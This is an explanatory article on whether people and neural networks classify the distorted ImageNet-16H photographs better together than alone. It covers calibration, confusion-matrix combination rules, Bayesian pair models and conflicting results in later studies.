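# Whether people and AI classify images better together than alone: evidence from the ImageNet-16H data

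## The images, the people and the question

ImageNet-16H is a public set of 4,800 distorted photographs. Each was labelled by several people and by a range of neural networks, which are computer programs that learn to recognise objects from labelled examples. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, built it to find out whether a person and a program together identify images more accurately than either does alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues described and released the data in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), and other groups were still using them in 2026.

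People and AI can classify images better together than alone, under certain conditions. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, used the ImageNet-16H data before its release. They found that a formula combining one person's label with one network's output made fewer errors than either alone, even when the network was weaker than the person. The gain depends on the two making different mistakes, and it shrinks when one is much better than the other. It also depends on the person and the network answering separately, with a program combining their answers. People who see a model's advice before deciding may do less well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations were on average less accurate than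 the better partner alone.

### Photographs and participants

The photographs come from ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 of them, 75 for each of 16 everyday classes. Five classes are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are means of transport (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six are household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). ImageNet's own categories are much narrower, so one class can include several of them. According to *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), the 1,200 photographs fall into 207 ImageNet categories.

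The researchers made the task harder by adding phase noise to the photographs. An image can be broken down mathematically into coarse and fine wave patterns, and the phase of each wave determines where its light and dark bands fall. Phase noise shifts the phase of each wave by a random amount between −ω and +ω degrees. The picture keeps its mix of coarse and fine patterns, but the waves no longer line up into clean edges, and objects begin to blend into the background. The researchers made four versions of each photograph, with ω set at 80, 95, 110 and 125, for a total of 4,800 images.

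The labels came from 145 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person classified 200 images, choosing one of the 16 classes and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. The published data contain 28,997 labels, three fewer than the expected 29,000, with at least six for every image. Each person labeled about 50 images at each of the four noise levels, or about three per class, which is very little data for learning one person's habits. Steyvers and colleagues therefore used a single set of parameters for all participants in their statistical model, though they note that it could allow for individual differences.

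*On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) looks at three public sets of human image labels and finds individual confidence ratings only in ImageNet-16H. People's accuracy varied systematically with the confidence they expressed. Steyvers and colleagues describe a label and a confidence rating for each classification but do not mention response times.

### The networks

Steyvers and colleagues used five convolutional neural networks, which recognize objects by building up from small visual patterns: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. All five had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. For each image, a network produces one number per class, and its label is the class with the highest number. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (2023) reports that the researchers rescaled the original outputs over the 16 classes to produce 16 numbers.

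Networks trained only on clean images classify heavily distorted ones poorly, and the researchers wanted classifiers with many different levels of accuracy. They therefore trained each network further on noisy images (fine-tuning) and kept four versions of it: one with no extra training, one with less than a full pass through the noisy training images, one with a single full pass (an epoch) and one with ten epochs. With five networks, this gave 20 variants.

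Some of these variants are more accurate than people when the noise is heavy. The error rates below come from Kerrigan and colleagues, who tested fine-tuned versions of two of the networks and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data.

| Phase noise | People | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| 95 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 17.2% |
| 110 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 19.1% |
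| 125 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 27.1% |

People are more accurate than both networks at the lowest noise level and much less accurate at the highest. VGG-19 overtakes them at noise 95 and GoogLeNet at 110. Training probably accounts for part of this, since a network fine-tuned for ten epochs has gone through the noisy training images ten times, whereas a participant saw 200 pictures. The crossover lets researchers study combinations in which the person is more accurate, the network is more accurate, or the two are about equal.

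People and networks can have similar error rates but make quite different errors. Steyvers and colleagues show six images on which all six human labellers reported low confidence and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. On another six images, all the people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. Bears appear in both groups, so the difference is not simply that some classes suit people and others suit machines. These images are hand-picked extremes and don't show how common such cases are, but they do show differences that a combination of people and networks can exploit.

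Several of the studies also use CIFAR-10H, a companion set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) reports that 2,571 Mechanical Turk participants provided 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph. The photographs have no added noise, and the labels do not include individual confidence ratings.

### Two meanings of complementarity

Researchers use "complementarity" to mean that people and machines do better together, but they do not all make the same comparison. Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly, a network labels 76 correctly, and a rule for merging their answers gets 84 right. The merged answers are more accurate than either the person's or the network's, which is called complementarity against individuals. Kerrigan and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the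 term in this sense.

Now suppose that merging the answers of two people gets 86 right, and merging those of two networks gets 79. The human–model pair, at 84, still beats each of its members, but anyone who already had one person's answer would have done better to ask another person than to consult the network. Complementarity against pairs fails here. It requires the human–model pair to be right more often than both a pair of people and a pair of models, and it is the sense in which Steyvers and colleagues use the word. If A stands for the accuracy of a pair, H for a human and M for a machine, their condition is

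A(H, M) > max{A(H, H′), A(M, M′)}.

Complementarity against pairs is normally the harder test. A second opinion, sensibly merged, should not make a labeller worse, so a human–model pair that beats two people and two models will usually also beat a single person and a single model. Someone with a person and a network available can use the comparison with individuals to decide whether to use both, and the comparison with pairs to decide whether a second labeller should be of the other kind.

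Guo and colleagues define a person and a model as complementary if some rule for combining their answers and confidence outperforms the better of the two. A pair can meet this definition even if a particular rule does not outperform the better one.

### Probabilities, calibration and independence

The numbers that a network assigns to the 16 classes add up to one, and researchers treat them as **model probabilities**. Kerrigan and colleagues give the example of a distorted image of a bear that a person labelled "dog". VGG-19 gave "bear" a probability of 0.86. The label "bear" alone would not show how high that probability was.

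The 0.86 can be taken at face value only if the network is well **calibrated**, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the images on which a well-calibrated network's top probability is 0.8, for example, it is right on about 80%. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A T above one makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the top label. For the bear, calibration lowered 0.86 to 0.78.

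Confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not show which answers to doubt. This happens if a labeller reports 75% confidence on every image and is right on 75% of them. Li and Steyvers use the term **metacognitive sensitivity** for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They point out that simple rescaling can often repair calibration after training, whereas improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

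People in these experiments give one label rather than a list of probabilities. To turn that label into probabilities, researchers can use a **confusion matrix**, a table of how often a labeller gives each label for each true class. If people call one bear in ten a dog, an answer of "dog" leaves some chance that the animal is a bear, and researchers can use the table to estimate that chance. With 16 classes the table has 256 entries, so estimating it from scratch takes a lot of labelled images.

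The last idea, **conditional independence**, is an assumption that makes merging easy. It holds if, once the true label is known, the person's answer doesn't help predict the network's. It can fail because some pictures of bears are less clear than others. The person and the network are both likely to misclassify a very unclear one, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more probable.

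Kerrigan and colleagues measured how far the data depart from the independence assumption by computing the conditional mutual information between human and network labels, which is zero when the assumption holds exactly. On CIFAR-10H it was between 0.030 and 0.043. On ImageNet-16H it was higher and grew with the noise, from 0.119 to 0.314 for VGG-19 and from 0.121 to 0.364 for GoogLeNet. They call this weak dependence. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because such estimates are too high when there are few labels and the errors are spread over many classes, as they are in heavy noise. But a second check, which used the networks' probabilities instead of their labels, showed the same trend.

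### Conflicting counts in later papers

Later papers give different figures for the size of the data set, but some of the differences are harmless. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that each of the 145 participants classified between 34 and 74 images, not 200. That range fits the share of one participant's 200 images that fell at a single noise level, and the paper uses 7,247 labels for low-noise images and 7,239 for high-noise ones, each close to a quarter of the 28,997 total. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) likewise counts 7,261 labels from 145 participants at noise 110, although it wrongly calls that the highest level available.

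Other figures are harder to reconcile with the original. Guo and colleagues report 145 participants and 20 models but analyse 4,000 human–AI pairs. If each participant is paired with each model once, there are only 2,900 pairs; 4,000 would need 200 participants. Guo and colleagues may have confused the number of participants with the number of images each one labelled, which was also 200, but they don't explain the figure. The discrepancy matters because their tests on ImageNet-16H use those pairs.

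*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reports 32,431 human predictions, 3,434 more than the published total, and does not say where the extra ones come from. ImageNet16H-PS, a later collection that grew out of the user study in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, is a possible source but a poor match, because that study used only noise 110 and Noorani and colleagues describe predictions at all four noise levels. In that study, new participants recruited through Prolific labelled the same 1,200 photographs with the help of prediction sets, which are short lists of labels that an algorithm chooses to contain the true label with a set probability. ImageNet16H-PS is best kept separate from the original data, as it is in *Should I stay or should I show?*, because people in the original experiment worked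 without help.

### Limits of the design

Because people labeled the images without help, the networks did not influence their labels, and researchers can try hundreds of merging rules on the same answers. For the same reason, researchers cannot use the original data to study how people react to a model's advice, such as whether they follow it too readily, ignore it, or learn over time when to trust it.

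The participants were online workers naming everyday objects. They had no special training and their answers had no serious consequences, so the results may not transfer to radiologists reading scans. Phase noise is artificial and gave the researchers fine control over difficulty, but fog, blur and bad lighting distort pictures in other ways, and people and networks might divide the errors differently on such pictures.

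The correct answers are ImageNet's own labels, which have faults. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the process of collecting the labels introduced biases that leading models rely on. The networks in ImageNet-16H learned from ImageNet labels and the participants did not, so any quirk in the labelling is likely to favour the networks. Using sixteen broad classes reduces the problem, since confusing two breeds of dog does not count as an error, but a photograph of a cat on a chair still has only one label that counts as correct.

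The five networks date from 2012 to 2017. They were standard choices when the Irvine group assembled the data, but current systems are far more capable. How much a newer model would gain from a human partner on these images would depend on how much more accurate it is than people and whether it still misclassifies different images than they do. The original labels and network outputs are not enough to determine either.

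## Combining a person's label with a model's probabilities

Voting cannot make one person and one network more accurate than the better of the two, because the vote always gives the label of whichever has more weight. To do better, a rule has to choose the person's label on some images and the network's on others. Kerrigan and colleagues built such a rule from the network's probabilities for each image and a record of which classes people confuse. They left out people's confidence ratings because people often judge their own confidence poorly and rating it takes time. Steyvers and colleagues later included the ratings in a larger model.

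### Deriving the rule

Call the true class of an image y, the person's label h and the network's 16 probabilities m. The aim is to find the probability of each class given both h and m. According to Bayes' theorem,

p(y | h, m) ∝ p(h | y, m) × p(y | m).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each class by the total over all 16 classes makes the results add up to one.

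The factor p(y | m) is the probability of class y given only the network's output m. Kerrigan and colleagues obtain it by temperature scaling the network's outputs. The factor p(h | y, m) is the probability that the person gives the label h when the class is y and the network's output is m. Estimating it directly would require data on how people answer for every possible output. Conditional independence makes this unnecessary, because p(h | y, m) then equals p(h | y), which is one entry in the person's confusion matrix.

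Now write m(j) for the calibrated probability of class j, and φ(i, j) for the chance that a person answers i when the true class is j. The rule is

p(y = j | h = i, m) = φ(i, j) m(j) / Σₖ φ(i, k) m(k).

The method multiplies the model's calibrated probability for each class by the probability that the person would give the observed label if that class were the true one. It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all classes. The class with the highest result is the combined answer.

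A person labelled the distorted image of a bear "dog". The calibrated VGG-19 gave "bear" a probability of 0.78, and the rule lowered this to 0.74. The other inputs below are invented, but they give a result close to the published one.

| True class | Calibrated model probability | Chance that a person answers "dog" | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.0468 | 0.73 |
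| Dog | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.0150 | 0.24 |
| The 14 others together | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.03 |

The network's probabilities give odds of 39 to 1 for bear over dog before the person answers "dog". People are 12.5 times as likely to give that answer for a dog as for a bear, so it cuts the odds to about 3 to 1. The combined label is still "bear", but the probability of "dog" rises from 0.02 to 0.24.

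Suppose instead that the network had given "dog" 0.10, with the extra 0.08 coming from the 14 other classes. The products become 0.0468 for bear, 0.0750 for dog and 0.0012 for the rest, so the combined answer is "dog", with probability 0.61. The network's top label and its confidence in that label have not changed. The answer switches from "bear" to "dog" once the network's probability for "dog" passes about 0.06, and the network's label alone does not include that probability.

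The combined answer can be a class that neither the person nor the network chose. If the network had given bear 0.50, cat 0.45 and dog 0.02, and people called one cat in ten a dog, the product for cat (0.045) would be higher than those for bear (0.030) and dog (0.015).

### Fitting the rule to data

Fitting the rule means estimating the confusion matrix and one temperature. With few labelled examples, estimating the matrix from simple counts would leave most of its cells at zero, and a zero rules out a class no matter how high the network's probability for it.

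Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from a prior, a provisional guess that the data gradually override. They assume that people are as accurate as the network was on its training images and that people's mistakes fall evenly across the other classes. For the temperature, they use a prior centred on about 1.65, which assumes the network is overconfident. Neither prior requires human labels.

For the tests on ImageNet-16H, they gave VGG-19 and GoogLeNet a new final layer with 16 outputs and trained both on 261,168 images with random amounts of phase noise between 0 and 130 degrees. They then split the human-labelled data at random, fitted the rule on 70% of it and measured errors on the other 30%.

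They write that they drew one human label at random for each image, but the numbers of examples they report do not fit this. Each noise level has only 1,200 photographs, yet they used between 5,067 and 5,152 examples per level for fitting and between 2,171 and 2,208 for testing. The totals match the number of human labels, so the same photograph probably occurs several times and may be in both the fitting and test sets. The rule cannot memorise photographs because it has no parameters tied to particular ones. Still, repeated splits of the same 1,200 photographs will understate how much the error rates would vary on new ones.

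### Results on ImageNet-16H

People misclassified 9.99% of images at noise 80, and VGG-19 misclassified 11.1%. The combination misclassified 6.62%, about a third fewer than people alone. Kerrigan and colleagues report 6.03% in an appendix for the same network and noise level. They do not explain the difference, which is about one standard deviation across their random splits.

The appendix has results for both networks at all four noise levels. The table shows percentage error rates, averaged over 25 splits. "Labels only" is a baseline that uses the network's top label but not its probabilities.

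| Network | Noise | Better of the two alone | Labels only | Uncalibrated probabilities | Calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 80 | 9.99 (person) | 6.78 | 7.52 | 6.03 |
| VGG-19 | 95 | 12.58 (network) | 9.01 | 9.02 | 7.89 |
| VGG-19 | 110 | 15.51 (network) | 14.07 | 12.59 | 11.62 |
| VGG-19 | 125 | 22.07 (network) | 21.89 | 19.45 | 19.63 |
| GoogLeNet | 80 | 9.99 (person) | 7.33 | 8.06 | 6.80 |
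| GoogLeNet | 95 | 14.07 (person) | 9.93 | 10.66 | 9.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 110 | 19.09 (network) | 15.43 | 14.78 | 14.09 |
| GoogLeNet | 125 | 27.06 (network) | 25.64 | 23.06 | 22.60 |

With calibrated probabilities, the combination was more accurate than either the person or the network alone in all eight cases, which is complementarity against individuals. The largest gain over the better of the two, 5.0 percentage points, came with GoogLeNet at noise 110, where people and the network differed in accuracy by only about four points. The smallest, 2.4 points, came with VGG-19 at noise 125, where people were wrong 40% of the time, almost twice as often as the network.

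A network can help people even when it is less accurate than they are. On CIFAR-10H, the network ResNet-110 misclassified 11.28% of images and people misclassified 4.62%, but combining the two reduced the error rate to 3.83%.

The rule can beat both the person and the network after fitting on as few as ten labelled examples. Ten examples leave nearly all cells of the confusion matrix at their starting values, so this early success must come mostly from the network's probabilities and a reasonable guess at people's overall accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried replacing the full matrix with a single number for people's accuracy. This version learned quickly, but its error rate often levelled off above that of the full rule, so knowing which classes people confuse does help once there are enough examples to learn it from.

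They also tried logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns weights for the person's label and the network's probabilities. It ended up less accurate than the rule on CIFAR-10H, and on ImageNet-16H it became more accurate only with several hundred labelled examples.

In some fields, correct answers are expensive or do not exist. Kerrigan and colleagues wrote a version of the rule that learns from only the people's labels and the network's probabilities. It starts with provisional values for the confusion matrix and the temperature, and uses the rule to estimate how probable each class is for each image. Then it refits the matrix and the temperature as if those estimates were the correct answers, and repeats both steps. The method extends a technique that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers.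 It needed more human labels than the version that learns from correct answers, but it also learned a combination that outperformed both the person and the network. However, it depends heavily on conditional independence, because it tends to treat a mistake that the person and the network share as a correct answer.

As a baseline that used only labels, Kerrigan and colleagues fitted a confusion matrix for the network as well as for the person, and combined the two labels. On CIFAR-10H this mostly failed. With ResNet-110 and 5,000 labelled examples, the error rate was 4.70%, no better than that of people alone. On ImageNet-16H with VGG-19, the baseline needed many labelled examples to become useful. Once it had them, its error rate at the low noise level of 80 was 6.78%, compared with 7.52% for the rule with uncalibrated probabilities. Badly scaled probabilities can therefore be worse than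 none if labelled examples are plentiful. At noise 125, the baseline was barely better than VGG-19 alone.

### Why equally accurate models differ as partners

The rule weighs the network's confidence against the person's reliability, so its accuracy depends on more than how often each of them is right. Kerrigan and colleagues express this with **confidence ratios**, which are odds on the true class y:

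r_m = m(y) / (1 − m(y)) and r_h = φ(h, y) / (1 − φ(h, y)).

They prove that the combination's accuracy is at least the probability that r_m ≥ 1/r_h. The rule gives the right answer whenever the product of the two odds, r_m and r_h, exceeds one. When the person's answer makes the true label look unlikely, the product exceeds one only if the network is confident enough in that label to compensate.

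This is a minimum, and the rule often does better. In the worked example above, r_m is 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, and r_h is 0.06/0.94, or about 0.06. Their product is well below one, yet the combined answer is right. The theorem covers the worst case, in which all the remaining probability is on a single wrong class and the person's label also points to that class. In the example, much of the remaining probability is spread over other classes.

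The published proof has a small gap because it works only if the probabilities of a person giving the same label to images from two different classes add up to at most one. The sum can exceed one if people overuse a label, for example by calling 99% of dogs and 6% of bears "dog". Rescaling each label's probabilities across the classes so that they add up to one closes the gap without changing the rule's answers.

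A two-class example shows how much a network's confidence can matter. Suppose three networks give identical labels to 200 images, and each is right on 150. A person is right on 160, with equal accuracy on both classes and on images that are easy or hard for the networks.

- One network is 75% confident every time. That is never enough to outweigh a person who is right 80% of the time, so the combination always follows the person and gets 160 right.
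- Another is 95% confident every time. The combination always follows the network and gets 150 right, fewer than the person alone.
- The last is 95% confident on 100 images, where it is right 95 times, and 55% confident on the other 100, where it is right 55 times. The combination follows the network on the confident half and the person on the rest, and gets 95 + 80 = 175 right.

The networks that give 160 and 175 are both perfectly calibrated. Calibration keeps the rule from giving a network too much or too little weight, but the gain over the person or the network alone comes from metacognitive sensitivity.

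Kerrigan and colleagues tested the effect of confidence on real data by changing only the temperature of VGG-19 at noise 80, which left its accuracy unchanged. At very high temperatures, the network's probabilities became nearly equal, and the combined error rate approached the person's. At very low temperatures, the network became extremely confident, and the combined error rate approached the network's own. The temperature fitted to the labelled data lay between these extremes and gave fewer combined errors than the temperatures that made the network overconfident or underconfident.

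In the table above, calibration also reduced the combined error rate in seven of eight cases. The exception was VGG-19 at noise 125, where the difference was too small to be meaningful. The choice of method matters too. Ensemble temperature scaling, a more elaborate technique, gave VGG-19 a higher combined error rate than no calibration at noise 95, 110 and 125. Kerrigan and colleagues describe their results as robust to the choice of calibration method, but these figures don't fully support that.

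They also proved that the average error in the rule's products is no larger than the error in the confusion matrix plus the error in the network's calibration. The proof assumes conditional independence, so it doesn't establish what better calibration does when that assumption fails.

### When the person and the network share evidence

Conditional independence becomes less realistic as the noise increases. One way to judge the size of the dependence that Kerrigan and colleagues measured is to divide it by how much information the person's label gives about the network's label when the true class is unknown. This ratio rises from about 4% at noise 80 to 21% at noise 125 for VGG-19, and from 4% to 26% for GoogLeNet.

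This seems to affect the probabilities that the rule produces. A common measure of miscalibration is **expected calibration error**, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence. Zero means perfect calibration. With VGG-19 calibrated on about 5,000 examples, the combination's error was 0.040 at noise 80, compared with 0.072 for the network alone. At noise 125, the combination's error was 0.085 and the network's was 0.073. With GoogLeNet, the combination was already worse calibrated than the network at noise 110. Even where the combination was worse calibrated, adding the person's label still made the answers more accurate.

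Applying temperature scaling a second time, to the combined probabilities, reduced the calibration error for VGG-19 at noise 125 from 0.085 to 0.045. This step cannot correct wrong answers because it does not change which label is most probable.

### Double counting

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, offer an explanation for this kind of failure, using a broader definition of calibration. A predictor is calibrated for a particular grouping of the images if it gives every image in a group the same probabilities and these match the actual share of each class in that group. If all the images are in one group, the predictor can only give the overall frequency of each class. It gives the best probabilities obtainable from the images' features when each group contains only images with identical features.

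They assume that the network and the person are each calibrated for some grouping of their own. They also assume that the person has private probabilities in mind and answers by drawing one label from them at random. From this they prove three things about the rule:

- If the two groupings are independent given the true class, the combination stays calibrated for the network's groups.
- In general it does not stay calibrated for the person's groups. One bear may be obvious to a person and another barely visible, but the answer "bear" enters the rule in the same way both times. The confusion matrix averages over the difference.
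- If the network already gives the best possible probabilities and the person works from the same features, the combination is worse calibrated than the network alone.

The last result is a case of double counting, which can cause wrong answers as well as excessive confidence. Suppose the only classes are bear and dog, and the best possible probability that a blurred shape is a bear is 0.7. A person who is right 80% of the time looks at the same blur and answers "bear". The 0.7 already takes into account all the information in that answer, so the probability should stay at 0.7, but the rule raises it to 0.90. If the person answers "dog", the rule changes the answer to "dog", with a probability of 0.63, although a bear is still more likely.

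A combiner that learns from examples how to use the two inputs can avoid this, because it can learn to ignore the person's label when the network is ideal. That may be why logistic regression overtook the rule on ImageNet-16H, where the dependence is stronger, but not on CIFAR-10H. Nalisnick and colleagues prove, however, that even the best possible such combiner is generally not calibrated for the person's groups, since it too receives only a single label. In their simulations, its calibration error was zero for the network's groups, but for the person's groups it was 0.09 when the person and the network shared features and 0.14 when they did not.

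### Testing calibration on photographs and skin lesions

Nalisnick and colleagues predicted from the theory that improving the network's calibration would always help the combination if the person and the network use independent features, but would at some point make it worse if they use the same features.

They tested the shared case on ImageNet-16H at noise 80, drawing one human label per photograph and combining it with VGG-19 outputs from the public data at a range of temperatures. The best-calibrated version of the network did not give the best combination on any of three measures. The combination was most accurate when the network's calibration error was 0.22, and best calibrated when it was 0.10. The combination's log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the true class, was lowest at 0.12. On each measure, at least three better-calibrated versions of the network gave worse combinations.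 Results on CIFAR-10H were similar, though there the researchers had deliberately made the human labels less reliable.

A calibration error of 0.22 probably means that the network was underconfident. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is wrong on 11% of images and overconfident at every confidence level can have a calibration error of at most 0.11. If the public version of VGG-19 was about as accurate as the one in the 2021 study, the most accurate combination used probabilities that were spread too evenly across the categories. Double counting could produce that result, because spreading one source's probabilities more evenly partly offsets counting the same evidence twice.

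To study independent features, the researchers used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with some information about each patient. The main network received only the images. Computer models replaced people so that the researchers could control what information each simulated person received.

| Simulated person | Information used | Network that gave the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | The same image | The worst calibrated for accuracy; the fifth-best calibrated for calibration error and log loss |
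| Network with image and patient data | The image, plus age, sex and lesion location | The third-best calibrated |
| Model with patient data only | Age, sex and lesion location | The best calibrated, on all three measures |

A fourth simulated person, a weaker network with lower-resolution images, also did not do best with the best-calibrated partner. The pattern fits the prediction, and it held when the researchers corrupted the simulated answers by replacing 10% to 30% of them with random wrong classes, or 20% or 40% with one fixed class. Across four simulated people, two measures and seven kinds of corruption, the prediction was right in 55 of 56 cases.

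These experiments support the theory more firmly than those with real people, but they involve extremes that rarely occur in practice. A "person" whose answers come from the same network can add only noise. In that case, the most accurate partner is presumably a network so overconfident that the extra label never changes its answer, which is the opposite of what seems to have happened on ImageNet-16H. Nobody in the study looked at both the lesion and the patient's record, as real doctors would.

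The photographs in ImageNet-16H are not a pure case of shared evidence either, because two observers can extract different information from the same pixels. Adding people's labels cut VGG-19's error rate from 11.1% to between 6% and 7%, which could not have happened if the labels had only repeated information already in VGG-19's output. Nalisnick and colleagues do treat the photographs as shared evidence, because people and the network receive the same pixels and because computer vision has overtaken people on ImageNet, which suggests that people have no important hidden information.

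The theorem concerns a network whose groups become finer, meaning that it learns to distinguish more images. The experiment instead changes the temperature, which stretches or flattens the same probabilities without making the groups finer. Images with different outputs before the change still have different outputs afterwards. The experiment shows how the rule responds to badly scaled confidence when evidence overlaps, but it is a weak test of what happens as networks approach the best possible predictions.

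Assigning each image to either the person or the network would avoid double counting, but Nalisnick and colleagues show that the assigning system must be able to identify the images on which the person is more likely to be right. If the person knows something the system cannot observe, such as a patient's history, the system will generally assign some cases to the wrong one of the two. A combination rule handles this more easily because the person's answer reflects some of the hidden information.

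### How far the two studies conflict

Kerrigan and colleagues found that, at noise level 80, a calibrated VGG-19 was a better partner than overconfident or underconfident versions. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the best-calibrated VGG-19 was never the best partner at that level. They describe their set-up as the same as Kerrigan and colleagues', but it differs in several ways.

| | Kerrigan and colleagues | Nalisnick and colleagues |
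|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Their own version, with a new 16-class layer | Outputs from the public data, amount of fine-tuning not stated |
| Examples for fitting | About 5,100 | About 840 |
| Examples for testing | About 2,200 | About 360 |
| Repetitions | 25 splits | 5 runs |
| Confusion matrix | Counts and a prior | Counts |
| Main measure of calibration | Log loss, used to fit the temperature | Expected calibration error |

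The figures for Nalisnick and colleagues follow from a 70/30 split of 1,200 photographs with one label each.

The 2021 and 2026 results conflict much less than they first appear to. The 2021 appendix reports an error rate of 6.03% with a fitted temperature and 7.52% with no calibration. Some other temperature could have produced a lower error rate than the fitted one, and the 2026 result requires only that.

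"Well-calibrated" also means different things in the two studies. In the 2021 study, fitting the temperature cut VGG-19's log loss substantially, from 0.71 to 0.52, but lowered its expected calibration error only from 0.085 to 0.072. The "calibrated" network was therefore still some way from perfect calibration. Its error was not far from the values of 0.10 and 0.12 at which Nalisnick and colleagues obtained their best-calibrated combination and their lowest log loss.

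The studies disagree about accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues found the fewest errors at the fitted temperature, while Nalisnick and colleagues found the fewest with a network whose calibration error was 0.22. The different versions of VGG-19 or the smaller test sets may explain this. In a test set of 360 photographs, each error adds 0.28 percentage points to the error rate. Because the error rate varies fairly little with temperature, a handful of photographs could move the best temperature from one end of the range to the other. The studies are much closer on log loss, which is steadier because it uses the full probabilities.

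Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reached a similar conclusion about advice in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They found that exaggerating a model's confidence can help people who see it, but in that setting the benefit depends on how people react.

Calibrating the network is still a sensible default for the rule, especially with only ten or so labelled examples. With a few hundred, it would be better to try several temperatures and keep the one that gives the best combined answers, because the ideal temperature depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the network's. Another option is to model that overlap explicitly, as Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) do in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*.

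## Human–model pairs compared with pairs of people and pairs of models

The 2021 rule assumes conditional independence, an assumption that Steyvers and colleagues dropped in 2022. Their Bayesian model estimates how strongly two labellers' judgements are correlated and gives less weight to a second opinion that mostly repeats the first. The model can combine any two labellers, so the team could also test whether a person and a network are more accurate together than two people or two networks.

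People and networks often classify images better together than alone, because people's judgements resemble a network's less than they resemble other people's. But to outperform a pair of people or a pair of networks, the person and the network have to be fairly close in accuracy. In the mathematical model used for this comparison, an ideal combination of a person and a network is never less accurate than either alone, however much their accuracies differ.

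### Hidden scores, choices and ratings

The model starts from the true label and describes how the person and the network arrive at their answers. Each of them has a hidden score for each of the 16 labels, and a higher score means that the label looks more plausible. The model draws the person's score λ_H and the network's score λ_M for a label together, from a two-dimensional bell curve:

- for the true label, the average scores are a_H for the person and a_M for the network;
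- for every other label, they are b_H and b_M;
- in both cases the scores vary around those averages with standard deviations σ_H and σ_M and correlation ρ.

The gap between a and b, in units of σ, measures how well a labeller separates the right label from a wrong one. The latent correlation ρ measures how much two labellers share impressions of the same image. If ρ is high and a bear looks somewhat like a dog to the person, the network tends to give "dog" a higher score too.

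The model then turns the scores into probabilities by passing each one through the logistic function, exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ)), and rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, with only three labels and scores of 2, 0 and −2, the function gives 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, which become probabilities of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The network's scores are known because the data include its probabilities, but the person's probabilities are not observed.

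The person then picks a label, usually but not always the most probable one. The chance of picking label j is proportional to exp(γ_j/τ), where γ_j is its hidden probability and τ sets how random the choice is. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez and colleagues later refitted a version of the model with τ fixed at 0.05. At that value, the top label is about 150 times as likely to be picked as the runner-up if it leads by 0.25, but about twice as likely if it leads by 0.04.

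The confidence rating depends on the hidden probability of the label the person picked. Two cut-points divide the range of probabilities into low, medium and high confidence, and another parameter adds some randomness near the boundaries. If the cut-points were 0.4 and 0.7, a person who picked a label with a hidden probability of 0.59 would usually report medium confidence.

To label new images, the researchers work backwards from the observed data to the missing labels. They give the program the true labels for some images and withhold the rest. A sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo then draws many sets of values for the unknowns, in proportion to how well each set fits the data. If an image's missing label is "bear" in 80% of the draws, the model gives "bear" a probability of 0.8. The same draws provide the estimate of ρ and its uncertainty.

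For two networks, both sets of scores are known and the steps for choice and rating are not needed. For two people, both sets are hidden and each person has a choice and a rating. People's hidden scores have no natural scale, so the refit fixes b_H at 0 and σ_H at 1. Its prior for ρ is flat between −1 and 1.

The model makes some strong simplifications. All wrong labels are equally likely on average, so a bear is no more likely to be mistaken for a dog than for an airplane, although Steyvers and colleagues also tried versions that corrected for such class-specific errors. The correlation is the same for true and false labels. The model also has no separate term for how hard an image is, so if heavy distortion hides a bear from both labellers, the effect can appear only as correlation.

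### Accuracy and correlation at low noise

The main results are for images at noise 80 and networks fine-tuned for one epoch. The researchers used fourfold cross-validation, fitting the model on three parts of the data and testing it on the fourth, so that each part served as the test once. They compared one pair of people, five pairs of a person and a network, and all ten pairs of networks.

Human–model pairs were more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of models, most clearly at higher noise levels. The exception was AlexNet, the oldest and weakest network. A person paired with AlexNet did not always do better than two people. In a separate comparison of signals, the best version of the human–model hybrid averaged 93.3% accuracy at noise 80 and 74.8% at noise 125 across the five networks.

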